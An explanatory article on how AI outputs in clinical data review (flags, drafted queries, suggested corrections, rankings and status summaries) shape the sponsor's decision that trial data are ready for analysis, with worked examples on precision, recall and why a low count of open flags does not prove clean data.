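# How AI outputs in data review can shape the decision that clinical trial data are fit for analysis

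## How trial data are reviewed and declared fit for analysis

Clinical trials test medicines and other treatments in human participants. The sponsor of a trial is the company or institution responsible for it, including the quality of its data. Participants attend the trial's sites, which are hospitals and clinics. At each site an investigator, usually a doctor, is responsible for the trial there and for the data the site reports. Before anyone compares the treatment groups, the sponsor has to make a readiness decision, which is a documented decision that the data are good enough to support a reliable result from a given analysis.

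AI systems now do part of the work that leads up to the decision that trial data are fit for analysis. They flag records that may be wrong, draft questions to sites, propose corrected values and rank items for people to review. A person still signs off, but relies on a review that the AI has partly shaped. Where an AI output can enter the decision depends on how that review runs, and most of the review's steps predate the AI.

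### One reading, from the clinic to the analysis

A hypothetical trial tests a drug for high blood pressure in 400 participants. Its primary outcome, the measurement used to draw the main conclusion, is systolic pressure (the higher figure in a reading) after twelve weeks. At the week-12 visit, a nurse measures 148 in one participant and writes it in the hospital notes. That note is the source record, the original record of the observation. Laboratory reports, participants' diary entries and the output of wearable sensors can also be source records, according to the glossary of the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of regulators and industry associations, wrote E6(R3), the international standard for running trials.

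A site coordinator copies the reading into the case report form, which the investigator uses to send the sponsor the information the trial protocol requires. These forms are now mostly electronic. The coordinator mistypes the reading as 184.

The entered value is then tested by edit checks, which are programmed rules. The value of 184 passes the first rule because it falls within the permitted range of 70 to 220. A second rule in this trial flags any reading that differs by more than 30 from the one at the previous visit. The previous reading was 150, a difference of 34, so the system raises a query, which is a documented question asking the site to confirm, explain or correct the value. If the coordinator had typed 158, it would have passed both rules. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023), such checks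 can run at the moment of entry, at intervals such as once a day, or when somebody starts them manually, and anyone who pauses one has to document and justify the pause.

The coordinator goes back to the note, finds 148, corrects the entry and gives a reason. The old value stays visible in the audit trail, the protected log of changes. A data manager for the sponsor reads the answer and closes the query. The site has to make the correction because a sponsor may not change an investigator's entries on its own authority.

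People also review data without waiting for a rule to flag a problem. Monitors, who oversee the sites for the sponsor, compare entries with source records, and they should compare more entries where the data matter more. A medical monitor, a physician on the sponsor's side, checks whether a participant's data make clinical sense together, for example whether dizziness reported in week 10 fits the blood pressures, the dose and the other drugs listed. Coders turn the site's free text ("felt faint on the stairs") into standard medical terms so that statisticians can count events, and the medical monitor may have to approve the coding.

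Laboratory, imaging, patient-reported and similar data never pass through the case report form. They make up most of what a trial collects, according to *A cross-source, system-agnostic solution for clinical data review* (Farnum, Ashok and colleagues, 2019), which describes the review software of Covance, a company that runs trials for sponsors. In a process called reconciliation, programmers write separate checks that compare these sources with one another, and data managers follow up mismatches, often by email or telephone because an outside laboratory has no access to the query system. If our participant went to hospital after fainting, the admission should appear with the same date in both the sponsor's safety database and the trial database.

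After that, data management staff lock the database, which means restricting editing access before final analysis. Any later change needs formal authorisation. The terms for different kinds of lock are used loosely. In *Database Closure* (2023), a chapter of the Society for Clinical Data Management's practice guide, a soft lock limits access while staff confirm that the data are suitable, a final or "hard" lock removes the ability to edit, and an interim lock takes a snapshot while the trial is still running. The chapter's wording dates from 2013, and the society put a new chapter on database lock out for public review until 20 March 2026. *Database Lock* (Ezra, 2024) describes the procedure at Imperial College London, where the statistician can ask the trial team during the soft lock to follow up missing or doubtful values. The hard lock follows only when the statistician is satisfied.

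Trial staff lock the database before they obtain the treatment codes and begin the analysis. This order preserves blinding, which means keeping people unaware of which treatment each participant receives. Someone who knew the treatments could, without any bad intent, question high readings in the drug group a little harder than those in the placebo group, which would make the drug look better than it is. Under the University of Dundee's *Standard Operating Procedure for Locking Clinical Databases* (Achison, 2025), staff request the randomisation codes only after the database is locked. The statistician can then match 148 to a treatment group and compare drug with placebo.

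### The readiness decision in E6(R3)

"Readiness decision" is a convenient name for something that E6(R3) spreads over several provisions. Five matter most.

| Section of E6(R3) | What the sponsor should do |
|---|---|
| 4.2.6(a) | Define data of sufficient quality for interim and final analysis, and get there by correcting errors and, where possible, omissions that have a meaningful impact on participants' safety or the reliability of the results |
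| 4.2.6(b) | Confirm and document the finalising work, following procedures set beforehand |
| 3.16.1(o) | Seek investigators' endorsement of their data at important milestones fixed in advance |
| 3.16.1(p) | Determine the data management steps to take before an analysis, and document their completion |
| 3.16.1(r) | Restrict edit access before handing over data for the final analysis and, in a blinded trial, before unblinding |

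None of the five contains a number, such as a permitted error rate or a limit on unanswered queries, so each sponsor has to write its own standard and be able to defend it. Section 4.2.6(a) uses the word "defined" but doesn't specify when. In practice, the sponsor has to define the standard beforehand, because it can hardly follow pre-specified procedures to meet a standard that it makes up on the day.

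The phrase "for a given analysis" reflects 3.16.1(p), which allows the steps to vary with the purpose. Suppose an independent committee of experts meets halfway through the trial to check whether the drug is harming anyone. It needs accurate data on deaths and hospital admissions, but it can do its check while questions about participants' diets remain open. The same database can therefore be ready for the committee's review but not for a final analysis. *Database Closure* allows cleaning before an interim lock to be limited to critical data, meaning data whose errors could meaningfully affect participants' safety or the reliability of the results.

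This also means that the lock is separate from the decision. Someone first judges the quality of the data, and the lock then restricts user accounts so that the data can't be changed.

All five provisions are in Annex 1 of the guideline. Annex 1 and the overarching principles took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued them as final guidance that September, under the title *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice (GCP)* (2025). According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the guidance does not bind the FDA or the public, and a sponsor may use another approach that satisfies the statutes and regulations. Under E6(R3) itself, sponsors may also depart from the annexes if they can justify the alternative and it achieves the same purpose.

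The EU and the US differ only on the status of Annex 2, which covers trials with remote visits, trials built into everyday care, and data from outside the trial such as health records. Annex 2 applies in the EU from 15 January 2027. In the US, the FDA's *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice: Annex 2* (2024) is a draft marked "not for implementation". Dawn Wydner, a compliance executive, wrote in Clinical Leader's *Proportionate Oversight, Provable Data* on 3 December 2026 that the FDA had announced no date. This difference has little effect on the readiness decision because the core provisions are already in place in both jurisdictions.

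### Who signs, and what they look at

The invented trial has 400 participants and, say, 500 fields for each, which makes 200,000 values. Nobody rereads them before signing. The people who approve the lock rely on other people's signatures and on counts.

Investigators sign for the data from their own sites, and the European Medicines Agency treats each signature as documented confirmation that those data are, among other things, original, accurate and complete. Under the agency's guideline on computerised systems, a single signature just before database lock is rarely sufficient, and signing records in batches undermines the purpose of signing. An investigator who first reviews two years of data just before lock has no real chance to catch an error while the site can still fix its cause.

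The sponsor's side involves more sign-offs. *Database Closure* recommends a checklist of tasks, each dated and initialled by the person who confirmed it: all data received, coding approved, outside data reconciled, and a quality audit done and its error rate recorded. The data manager, the statistician, and someone from each of the monitoring and clinical teams, for example, then give their approval before anyone removes edit access. Dundee brings the same people together in a pre-lock meeting, where at least the chief investigator (who leads the trial across all sites) and the statistician, if the trial has one, authorise the lock. Sponsors often hire a contract research organisation to do much of this work, but they remain accountable for the integrity of the data, as the *Data Governance Framework* (2025), a joint document from the industry groups ACRO and TransCelerate, makes clear.

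The counts come from tracking software. The system that Farnum and colleagues built shows queries by site, form, status and age, along with pages that sites have yet to enter or monitors have yet to verify. Another screen summarises how clean and complete each participant's data are, and the developers intend it for judging whether data are ready to lock. It draws on a data store that refreshes overnight.

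Such figures are useful, but it is easy to read too much into them. If 388 of the 400 participants count as clean, the figure is 97 per cent whether the other twelve each lack a form about diet or each lack the week-12 blood pressure.

The query count depends on the checks as much as on the data. Farnum and colleagues point out that many open queries on one form can come from a faulty check or a badly designed page. Conversely, a trial with few, weak checks will have few queries. When no queries are open, the sponsor has closed every query raised, but the data may still contain wrong values that nobody queried.

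Institutions also differ on how many queries may remain open. Achison's procedure for Dundee requires every query to be closed before the pre-lock meeting. Ezra's procedure for Imperial has the trial team agree beforehand with the chief investigator or sponsor on an acceptable number of outstanding queries, optionally split into critical and non-critical, and an acceptable error rate in the final quality check. Dundee's rule is simpler to audit, but Imperial's is closer to the wording of E6(R3), which is concerned with errors that have a meaningful impact. Imperial's rule also requires someone to identify the queries that have such an impact.

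### What the decision does not settle

A sponsor can declare its data ready for analysis even if they still contain errors. *Database Closure* says that most large clinical databases contain some, and advises reopening a locked one only for errors in safety or efficacy data that may affect the analysis and the study's conclusions. Smaller errors can be logged, with the reason for leaving them and the name of whoever decided. Ezra's procedure covers the same situation under "Locking with unclean data". It requires the statistician and chief investigator to take part in the decision, and later users of the data must be able to find out what the team left uncleaned. A team that unlocks the database must check the audit trail before relocking it, to confirm that only the approved changes were made.

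Deciding which participants to include in an analysis is separate from deciding whether the data are ready. Suppose a participant in the placebo group received the active drug by mistake for a month, and the site recorded this accurately. The record needs no correction, but whether the participant belongs in the main comparison depends on how the analysis sets are defined. These are the groups of participants whose data enter each calculation. E6(R3) treats data finalisation, unblinding and allocation to analysis sets as distinct decisions, and under section 3.16.2(d) the sponsor should set the criteria for including or excluding participants in advance. Otherwise, a team could influence the result by dropping inconvenient participants and calling it data cleaning.

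The sponsor's judgment of data quality is not final, because regulators review the data it submits. Their inspectors can also examine records and facilities at the sites, the sponsor and its contractors, possibly years after the lock. Wydner writes in Clinical Leader that the inspector's question about a data point is "How do you know?" A signed checklist is only part of an answer, and an inspector who then finds that the primary outcome does not match the hospital notes can still conclude that the data were never fit for analysis.

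### Two trials with errors

The definition is easier to judge against cases. Both of these have the invented trial's 200,000 values, and both are about to lock.

In trial A, a quality audit finds 900 errors, all in the start dates of vitamin supplements and the spelling of their brand names. In trial B, it finds 8 errors, all week-12 systolic blood pressures recorded 30 mmHg too low. All 8 participants happen to be in the drug group, which has 200 people, so the errors lower that group's average by 8 × 30 ÷ 200 = 1.2 mmHg. If the drug lowers pressure by 3 mmHg more than placebo does, the trial will report 4.2 mmHg, an effect 40 per cent too large.

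Relying on a single error rate would lead a sponsor to lock the wrong trial. Trial A's rate is 0.45 per cent and trial B's is 0.004 per cent, so a sponsor with a limit of 0.1 per cent across all fields would hold back A and lock B. If the sponsor counts the primary outcome separately, trial B's error rate for that outcome is 2 per cent (8 wrong values out of 400). Under 4.2.6(a), trial A can be ready with its errors documented, but trial B is not ready until sites have checked those readings against the source records.

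Blinding makes trial B harder to review. Before the lock, nobody on the review team knows that the 8 participants all took the drug. If 4 of them had been on placebo and the two groups were the same size, the shifts in the two groups would have cancelled in the comparison. The team can't count on that, so it has to treat any cluster of errors in the primary outcome as though it might all be in one group.

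Trial A is also a little less harmless than it sounds. If most of the wrong dates come from one site, where staff entered the same date for everyone, the sponsor has reason to doubt that site's blood pressures too. And if one of the "supplements" turns out to be a drug that lowers blood pressure, the field was important all along. *Data Governance*, a set of slides from February 2025 by Lisbeth Bregnhøj of the Danish Medicines Agency, who belonged to the group that drafted the E6(R3) guideline, lists among the clarifications in the approved text that criticality is a spectrum, not a yes-or-no category. A sponsor still has to choose where to put its effort. In an example Wydner gives in Clinical Leader, the sponsor makes monthly checks on the supplier of the system that records the primary outcome, and rates the supplier of training materials as low risk.

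### Precision and recall

Trial B's errors do damage only if nobody finds them. Two measures describe how well a checking method finds errors, and they apply equally to an edit check, a human reviewer and an AI system. Both concern flags, which are marks that a record may be wrong. The sponsor's reviewers see each flag and may send the site a query about it.

Take 1,000 records, of which 20 contain a real error. A tool flags 40 of them.

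| | Real error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 955 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged records that contain an error, here 15 out of 40, or 37.5 per cent. Recall is the share of all errors that the tool flagged, here 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. Reviewers spend time on false alarms when precision is low (25 here), and errors remain in the data when recall is low (5 here).

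Raising recall usually lowers precision. On a more sensitive setting, the same tool might flag 100 records and catch 19 of the 20 errors. Recall would rise to 95 per cent, but precision would fall to 19 per cent, and reviewers would have 81 false alarms to check.

Precision and recall also differ in how easily a sponsor can learn them. Reviewers measure precision in the course of their ordinary work, because they judge every flag anyway. Recall depends on how many errors are among the 960 records the tool didn't flag, and estimating it requires checking a sample of those records against the source records. If 5 of the 960 contain errors, a random sample of 200 would turn up about one, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Once reviewers have dealt with all 40 flags, the count of open queries on these records can be zero while the 5 missed errors are still in the database.

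## What AI systems produce during data review

An AI system can add five kinds of output to a data review: flags, draft queries, suggested corrections, rankings of records for review and summaries of the state of the data. These outputs enter the review at different points, and the site sees only some of them.

Sponsors have a financial reason to want AI help with data review. Abbidi and Gali (2026), in *Implementation of AI for Future Clinical Data Review*, cite an analysis in which the average trial needed 21,104 queries. Of these, 7,560 were manual and cost about €150 each, or roughly €1.1 million per trial.

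### One adverse event, five outputs

An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence in a trial participant, whether or not the treatment caused it. In the invented blood pressure trial, participant 117 falls ill in week 6. The site coordinator enters the event as "nausea", picks "mild" from the list of severities and types a short narrative: "Severe nausea and vomiting. Admitted to hospital overnight for fluids. Recovered." Every field is filled in with a permitted value, but "mild" appears to conflict with the narrative.

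The problem may extend beyond one word, because a coordinator who thought of this event as mild may not have reported it to the sponsor at once. Regulators class an adverse event as serious if it leads to a hospital admission, even if the symptoms were mild, and sites normally have to report serious events immediately.

| Output | For participant 117 | Where it enters the review | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
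| Flag | "Severity may be too low for the narrative" | After data entry, before a reviewer judges the record | Sponsor only |
| Drafted query | "The form gives the severity as mild, but the narrative mentions severe nausea and a hospital admission. Please confirm or correct." | Between the reviewer's judgement and the message to the site | Sponsor, and the site once a reviewer sends it |
| Suggested correction | Change "mild" to "severe" | When someone works out what the value should be | Sponsor, and the site only if the query passes it on |
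| Ranking | Third of 640 adverse events in the review list | Before review, when a reviewer chooses what to open | Sponsor only |
| Summary of data status | "640 adverse events entered, 22 flagged, 618 without findings" | At review meetings and before the readiness decision | Sponsor only |

If a reviewer dismisses the flag on participant 117, the site never learns of it. The edit check that caught the blood pressure of 184, by contrast, sent the site a query without anyone reviewing it first.

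A suggested correction requires a further step, because "severe" gets into the database only if the site enters it. Abbidi and Gali likewise propose a kind of system in which AI cannot edit the live database independently. Medical coding is different because the sponsor's coders choose the standard term for each event, so software that suggests a term is proposing a value for a field that the sponsor controls. Pfizer uses such a tool, Smart Medical Coder, according to an interview with two of its executives in Vaccine Insights' *Bioinformatics and AI/ML tools to streamline vaccine discovery, development, and manufacturing* (2026).

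A ranking affects what a reviewer opens first and what they leave until last, without changing any data or sending anyone a question. The summary goes to people who may never open participant 117's record, such as the statistician who approves the lock. The statistician sees this event only as one of the 22.

The outputs also depend on one another. A system will usually draft queries only for records it has flagged, rank those records above the rest, and count the flags for its summary. If it had missed the mismatch, it would have drafted no query, ranked participant 117 near the bottom of the list, and listed 619 events without findings in its summary.

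### How a system arrives at a flag

A programmed rule is the oldest method. For this event, a programmer could write a rule that raises a flag if the severity is "mild" and the hospital admission box is ticked. The rule gives the same result every time, and anyone can read it to see why it raised a flag. It fails if the form has no such box, or if the coordinator left the box blank and put the admission in the narrative. A rule can search the narrative for "hospital", but it will flag "not admitted to hospital" and miss "kept on the ward overnight".

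Statistical anomaly detection compares each value with the others and flags unusual ones, without needing a rule about hospitals. The simplest measure is the z-score, the distance of a value from the average in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the values spread). If the week-12 readings average 145 with a standard deviation of 12, the mistyped 184 has a z-score of (184 − 145) ÷ 12 = 3.25, so a cut-off of 3 would catch it. If the coordinator had typed 158 instead of 148, the z-score would be about 1.1, and this method would miss the typing error that the edit checks also missed.

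Abbidi and Gali list several refinements. A robust z-score uses medians so that a few extreme values don't distort the score. A control chart adds up small deviations over time and can reveal gradual changes, such as a blood pressure monitor that drifts upwards by 1 mmHg a month. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random points and gives the highest anomaly scores to records that take few splits to separate from the rest. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild records. A record that it rebuilds badly is probably unlike the ones it learned from.

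These methods work best on patterns across a whole site, such as readings that end in 0 too often or measurements that are implausibly regular. In one demonstration that Abbidi and Gali describe, TransCelerate applied statistical monitoring to data from 1,554 participants at 178 sites. These methods are little help with participant 117, because mild nausea is a very common adverse event and the two fields look odd only to someone who understands the narrative.

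Some language models extract information from that text. Pfizer's first tool used BioBERT, a model trained on biomedical writing, to pick out drugs and possible diagnoses. Proffitt (2021) reported this in *How Pfizer Used Intelligent Machines to Take on Clinical Data*, based on a conference talk by Prasanna Rao, then Pfizer's head of AI and data science. For participant 117, a model of this type would mark "severe nausea" as a symptom and "admitted to hospital" as an event, and other software would then compare both with the severity field.

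Generative models, the type behind chatbots, can also do the comparison. The software first gathers the trial's records on participant 117 and writes them out as text. These include the event form, the narrative, laboratory results from the same week and other drugs. The software adds instructions, such as the trial's definitions of mild, moderate and severe. The model then generates an answer piece by piece, often in a fixed format with separate fields for the type of problem, the explanation and the query text. Ordinary code checks the format and stores the result as a flag.

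An AI system's explanation can be fluent but wrong. Abbidi and Gali report warnings that generative models can introduce unfounded reasoning or invented data unless developers constrain the output and tie it to evidence. In data review, for example, a model might generate a query about a three-day admission when the narrative mentions only one night.

### Octozi, from data feeds to a sorted list

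The Octozi platform combines most of these parts. *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Medical Data Cleaning* (Purri, Patel and Deurell, 2025) describes it in some detail. All three writers work for Octozi, the company that makes the platform.

The platform first combines data from the case report forms, the safety database, central laboratories and participants' own reports in a common structure, and links each item to its source. A reviewer can then check participant 117's admission without logging in to four systems.

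Next, the software compares each item with the participant's history. It looks for related events close together in time, such as raised liver enzymes 72 hours after the start of a drug that can harm the liver. It also uses medical context to tell expected changes from suspicious ones. For example, a fall in platelets (the blood cells that help clotting) is expected after chemotherapy but warrants review if it has no apparent cause.

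For detection, Octozi uses language models that it built by further training Llama 4, Meta's 2025 model family, to clean trial data. It combines them with hand-coded rules of thumb that it developed with experienced medical reviewers. The platform also uses outside references such as FDA drug labels, which can show that a drug is unsuitable for the condition a site says it was given for.

Octozi shows the reviewer its flags in a table with colour-coded severity and a short narrative explaining each finding. It also drafts query text to fit the type of discrepancy, which the reviewer can change or reject. Its sorting algorithms rank critical entries that may contain discrepancies first and entries that are probably clean last. Each narrative summarises a single finding, not the data status of a site or a whole trial.

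Purri and colleagues tested the detector on synthetic participants, which they made by recombining adverse events, drugs, procedures and medical histories from a real phase III cancer trial with more than 150 patients. Experts edited the results to make medical sense. The team then planted errors in 10 per cent of the data points, in six categories that senior clinical staff had named as common, including a severity that didn't fit the description of the event. The company uses a case like participant 117's, severe nausea with hospitalisation coded as "mild", to illustrate what its models can detect.

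On these data, the detector alone found 97.5 per cent of the planted errors (its recall), but roughly 23 of every 100 flags were false alarms (a precision of 77.2 per cent). It named the right category of discrepancy 83.6 per cent of the time. The text of the drafted query depends on the category, so a flag on the right record with the wrong category can lead to a question about the wrong thing, for instance the date of a drug when the problem is the severity.

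These are the company's own figures for August 2025, and they describe the software before any of the ten reviewers in its separate experiment used it. The test was fairly easy for the detector because all the planted errors belonged to known categories and one data point in ten was wrong. The same detector would have lower precision if errors were rarer, because there would be fewer errors to find and more correct records to flag by mistake. General-purpose language models have advanced a good deal since Llama 4, so a system built on a current one may well do better, but measuring any improvement would require a new test.

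### A model to interpret, code to judge

Octozi's language models help decide whether something is wrong. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes PROVE, a system that gives language models a narrower role. They may help interpret what a table contains, but programmed validators make every numerical and logical check. PROVE checks the tables, figures and listings that statisticians prepare for a trial's report, not the data that sites enter.

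Suppose a safety table for a group of 200 has a row labelled "Participants reporting one or more events", with the entry 130 (56.0%). The model has to recognise that this row means the same as "Any adverse event" in the validator's vocabulary. The validator, rather than the model, then calculates 100 × 130 ÷ 200 = 65.0 and reports the printed 56.0 as an error.

To test PROVE, Lu and colleagues generated ten synthetic sets of reports for a lung cancer trial. They kept a clean version of each and planted 15 errors in a copy. When the labels matched the validators' vocabulary, every automated version of the system found every error and raised no false alarms. The team then reworded some of the labels without changing their meaning.

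Recall fell to 0.474 in the versions without a language model, including one that compared spellings and one that compared numerical representations of meaning. With ChatGPT 5.2 interpreting the labels, recall was 0.993 and precision 1.000, and the system missed only one error. On a more lenient count, which also gives credit when a related rule finds the altered number, the best version without a language model reached 0.588. All the versions used the same arithmetic, so the gain came from interpreting labels, not better checking.

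Seven biostatisticians each reviewed one set without AI, for between 15 minutes and an hour, and their average recall was 0.467. They were short of time, and a full independent check would probably find more. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they planted only errors of types for which PROVE already had rules, so the score of 0.993 doesn't show how well it would find other errors that real reports can contain.

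This division of labour would suit part of participant 117's record. A model could extract "admitted to hospital: yes" from the narrative, and a programmed rule could compare that with the recorded severity and the field for serious events. A reviewer could then see exactly why the flag appeared. But whether nausea that needs a night of fluids is moderate or severe can't be settled by a formula, so a clinician has to judge it or the site has to explain what happened.

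### Finding an error without knowing the right value

Purri and Lu both scored their systems against errors they had planted. A live trial has no corrected copy of the database to compare with, and an odd value may be correct. Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, studied how AI agents handle this. Agents are language models set up to carry out a task in several steps, often with tools.

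The study compared seven configurations on three datasets: German credit records, electronic health records and readings from radiation sensors. Each configuration ran three times on each original dataset and three times on a version with planted errors, for a total of 126 runs. Only the runs on the versions with planted errors could be scored. Each of these versions contained 30 to 33 errors and 5 values that were unusual but valid.

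The table shows averages over the planted runs for five of the configurations. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high.

| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F1 | Proposed repairs with the right value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed checks, no language model | 0.687 | 0.484 | 0.561 | 0 |
| Language model with column descriptions and sample records | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0 |
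| Language model with a statistical profile of the data | 0.727 | 0.200 | 0.307 | 0 |
| The same, with tools to run programmed checks | 0.884 | 0.267 | 0.402 | 0.028 |
| The same, with retrieved evidence and a cautious repair policy | 0.885 | 0.302 | 0.421 | 0 |

The programmed checks performed better because they found more of the errors, although a larger share of their detections were false alarms. This comparison is too narrow to establish that rules beat language models in general. The agents ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and were given at most ten sample records in their instructions. About a third of the planted errors were missing values, which a simple programmed check can find. Stronger models with fuller access to the data could outperform the programmed checks.

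The last column is more informative about suggested corrections. Even the best configuration hardly ever proposed the right value, and the cautious one attempted no repairs in the planted runs. A better model will not fully solve this, because the right value is often not in the data. When the coordinator typed 184, the true reading of 148 existed only in the nurse's note. A system might correctly guess that two digits had been swapped, but it could not confirm the guess from the database alone.

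Fadlallah's framework therefore gives an agent options besides repair. The agent can make a safe repair, make a conditional repair that rests on a stated assumption, only flag the value, preserve it as possibly valid, refer it to a person, or reject an unsupported repair. A referral seems right for participant 117 because the severity may be wrong, but so may the narrative, if the coordinator pasted in text from another participant's notes.

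### What sponsors use in 2026

One of the fuller public accounts comes from Lynne Cesario, who leads Pfizer's AI work in risk-based monitoring. In the *Vaccine Insights* interview, held in January 2026, she describes a tool called Smart Data Quality that Pfizer uses day to day. It combines machine learning, language processing and programmed rules to detect discrepancies, explain them and write query text, with a person in the loop. Pfizer also uses AI to search audit trails for patterns such as large amounts of data entered at unusual hours or similar values recurring across several patients. Cesario says these patterns can point to fraud but more often come from faulty instruments or a misunderstood protocol.

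The tool began in 2020 as Smart Data Query, which Pfizer developed with the software company Saama. According to Proffitt, it covered adverse events, laboratory results, dosing, other medications, medical history and electronic diaries. Pfizer trained it on past data, and data managers rated its predictions with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Rao put its accuracy at 85 to 95 per cent, up from a baseline of 70 per cent, and its false negative rate below 1 per cent.

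That last figure shows that the tool rarely missed what Pfizer's staff had caught, but it does not establish a recall of 99 per cent for all real errors. A false negative here meant that a human had raised a query and the model had made no prediction, so an error that both the data manager and the model overlooked didn't count.

Cleaning the data at the end of a trial can take more than 30 days, according to Pfizer's *mRNA and Artificial Intelligence for Advanced Vaccine Innovation*. In its best-known claim, the company says the data from its COVID-19 vaccine trial were ready for review 22 hours after the number of cases reached the threshold for the main analysis. "It saved us an entire month," said Demetris Zambas, who led data monitoring and management.

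The account shows that Pfizer used the tool in the trial and that the data were ready quickly, but not how much of the speed came from AI. Pfizer credits "process and technology optimizations", including the tool, and doesn't compare the trial with a similar one that didn't use it. It also doesn't report how many errors the tool found or missed. Rao estimated that the tool cut the time from data capture to query by almost half. That estimate covers a different part of the work, but a saving of that size would not reduce 30 days to 22 hours.

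Saama now sells the product to other companies, and announced in 2024 that Pfizer would extend it to more of its studies. Saama's *Smart Data Quality (SDQ) AI-assisted data reviews* describes a process in which models scan data as they arrive, the software attaches predefined query text to each finding, and a data manager confirms, edits or rejects the query before it enters the ordinary workflow. Coded checks run alongside the models. Saama reports that a query now takes about 3 minutes instead of about 30, although it also gives the old time as 27 minutes. These figures measure only speed, so they don't show whether the queries were worth sending.

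Other suppliers have similar products or plans. IQVIA, a large contract research organisation, has a clinical data review agent that combines automated checks with specialised AI agents. NVIDIA, which supplies software for IQVIA's agents, claims that this one cuts data review from seven weeks to two in the best case. Veeva, which makes trial software, planned to release AI agents for clinical data in December 2026, according to the Journal for Clinical Studies.

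It is harder to say how common such tools are. Zambas told *Vaccine Insights* that some companies use AI across their work, while others run limited pilots or are still testing whether it works. The most detailed survey is an old one from 2024, in which the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development questioned 302 people in the industry. According to Metherell's *The Execution Gap*, 10.7 per cent reported full implementation of AI and 22.1 per cent partial implementation, but these figures cover 36 development activities, of which data review is only a part.

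Wide use alone would not show that the tools work well. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) scored the maturity of the evidence for different uses of AI in running trials on a scale from 0 to 8, and no use scored above 6. The evidence was strongest for matching patients to trials and weaker for data cleaning. Most of the studies behind the scores used existing data or tested the technology outside a live trial.

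## What a flag, or the lack of one, says about data quality

As database lock approaches, a sponsor that uses a flagging tool will usually see the number of open flags fall towards zero. It is tempting to conclude that few flags remain, so the data are clean. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The tool examined all the data that matter for the analysis.
2. Reviewers and sites judged each flag correctly and fixed the errors behind them.
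3. The tool flagged nearly all the errors in this trial's data, including the kinds that could change the result.
4. Any errors that remain are too few, too small or too scattered to matter.

A low count of open flags means only that reviewers have dealt with the flags. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses the flag on participant 117, whose severe nausea the site recorded as mild, the count falls by one but the error stays in the data. Reviewers also can't tell from the count which data the tool examined. For their test, Purri and colleagues selected the 8 form datasets most relevant to adverse events from the 51 in the original cancer trial. A tool confined to those 8 would raise no flags on the other 43, even if they contained errors.

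### Flags when errors are rare

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, each a single data point that is either right or wrong, and 10 per cent are wrong. Suppose also that the detector performs as Octozi's did on synthetic data, with a recall of 97.5 per cent and a precision of 77.2 per cent. It would find 975 of the 1,000 errors and miss 25. Since 77.2 per cent of its flags are correct, it would raise about 1,263 flags (975 ÷ 0.772), of which 288 would be false. Those 288 come from 9,000 correct records, so the false-positive rate is 3.2 per cent.

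If only 1 per cent of the records are wrong, and recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, the detector finds 97 or 98 of the 100 errors. It also raises about 317 false alarms, because there are now 9,900 correct records. Precision falls to about 24 per cent. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a lower error rate. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

| Per 10,000 records | 10% wrong | 1% wrong | 0.143% wrong |
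|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 100 | 14.3 |
| Errors flagged | 975 | 97.5 | 13.9 |
| False alarms | 288 | 317 | 320 |
| Total flags | 1,263 | 414 | 333 |
| Precision | 77% | 24% | 4% |
| Errors missed | 25 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

*Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* reports audits at 24 sites in four trials, which compared database entries with source records and found an average of 14.3 errors per 10,000 fields (0.143 per cent). *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008. It found error rates of 0.14 per cent when two people typed in the same data separately, 0.29 per cent when one person did, and 6.57 per cent when staff extracted data from medical records. These studies are old, and they did not count the same things as Octozi's test, which looked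 for medical inconsistencies between fields. Still, the 10 per cent error rate that Purri and colleagues planted is higher than any of the pooled rates, so a sponsor should expect lower precision in a live trial than in the test.

A flag multiplies the odds that a record is wrong by 97.5 ÷ 3.2, or about 30. Odds of 1 to 9 rise to about 3.4 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 rise only to about 0.3 to 1. The absence of a flag divides the odds by about 39, which would be strong evidence that any one record is correct, provided that recall really is 97.5 per cent in this trial.

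Reviewers can't confirm that figure from the flags. Suppose the 10,000 records contain 200 errors rather than 100, and the detector's recall is only 50 per cent. It finds 100 errors and raises 314 false alarms, so reviewers again see 414 flags and confirm about 100 of them. Reviewers see almost the same results in both cases, but the detector has now missed 100 errors instead of two or three.

More work on the flagged records would not show how many errors were missed in the unflagged ones. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that selects items for people to review, such as the searches lawyers use to find relevant documents. A second database could have the same flagged records but an error in every unflagged one. Someone who checks only flagged records sees the same thing in both databases,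 so any limit they put on the number of missed errors has to allow for every unflagged record being wrong.

Similarly, when AI agents check their own work, their error flags are usually right, but the lack of a flag doesn't show that the work is correct. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on computer tasks. When an agent's check reported an error, the report was correct 93 per cent of the time on average, but many wrong solutions passed the checks.

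### Recall for the errors that matter

A recall figure is an average over the mix of errors the testers chose. The six categories in Octozi's test were an unsuitable drug given for an adverse event, a mismatch in timing between a drug and an event, a wrong severity, a mismatched change of dose, a wrong judgement of what caused an event, and an event without supporting data. None covers a mistyped blood pressure, so the 97.5 per cent recall doesn't show how many wrong values the tool would find in the invented trial's primary outcome.

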